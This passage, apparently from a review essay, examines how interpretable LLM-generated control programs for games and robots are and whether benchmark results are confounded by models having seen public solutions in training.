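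Longer programs are much harder to understand. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a StarCraft policy with a clear extract in which a ranged unit retreats if an enemy fighter comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 shortly after the unit has fired. The complete program has more than 150 lines and no comments. It identifies its map from the length of the observation, makes fixed moves at the start of the battle, and refers to an enemy's type as `r[6]`. A patient programmer could work this out and see why the program fails on another map, but few people could use the program to predict a unit's next move.

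Some policies are programs only in a formal sense. One of Zhang and colleagues' policies for a hopping robot estimates each action from 48,000 recorded examples. The procedure is readable, but the behaviour depends on the examples, and a prototype method with that many prototypes would not count as interpretable. The policy from a second run on the same task used 24,000 examples selected by a different criterion and scored 12.5, compared with 45.8 for the first. A person can compare the two criteria but could hardly have predicted the difference in scores from the code.

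In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to improve policies for Lunar Lander. Their best policy has 59 lines and separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes. It succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO, but its average reward was lower (144 against 214). If these percentages come from the ten episodes used to score each policy during the search, the difference is one landing. Guo and colleagues write that further search shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their results list only 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search.

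None of these studies asked people to read a generated program and predict what it would do. The researchers mostly prompted the models for high scores, though Ahmed and colleagues also told the model to prefer a few clear cases to one elaborate expression. A designer could also automatically score programs on length, or reject any program with tests that never change the action.

### Benchmarks the models may already know

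Pong, Flappy Bird, Lunar Lander and the StarCraft maps are public, and people have published many solutions to them, so a language model trained on public code has probably seen some. Ahmed and colleagues withheld the rules of Flappy Bird, but the object list includes `bird` and `pipe`, which identify the game. Most of the changed grids and battles in Zhang and colleagues' transfer test are also standard published versions. Guo and colleagues warn that performance could degrade in domains outside a model's training data, but none of the studies measured by how much.

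The results without source code are ambiguous for this reason. GPT-6 Astra may have done almost as well because it learned enough from trials, or because it remembered the code that Zhang and colleagues withheld. Two results suggest that it did not remember all of the code. In a grid task with four rooms, programs written with the code used the rule that each inner wall has exactly one opening and took 28 steps on average, while programs written without the code explored the walls and took 34. The large difference on the kitchen task would also be hard to explain if the model had memorized the code. It could still have known from other people's solutions what a good controller looks like.

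A language model's prior knowledge is a problem when researchers treat success in old games as evidence about a new domain, though not when someone simply wants a readable controller for a familiar machine. Researchers could test whether success depends on this knowledge by giving the objects meaningless names, or by changing a rule in the source code so that the standard strategy fails. A milder test removed the intermediate rewards from Lunar Lander. The programs still landed almost every time, but the original way of landing was also still correct. An unfamiliar game with its own physics and goals would be a better substitute for a new domain such as a hospital ward.
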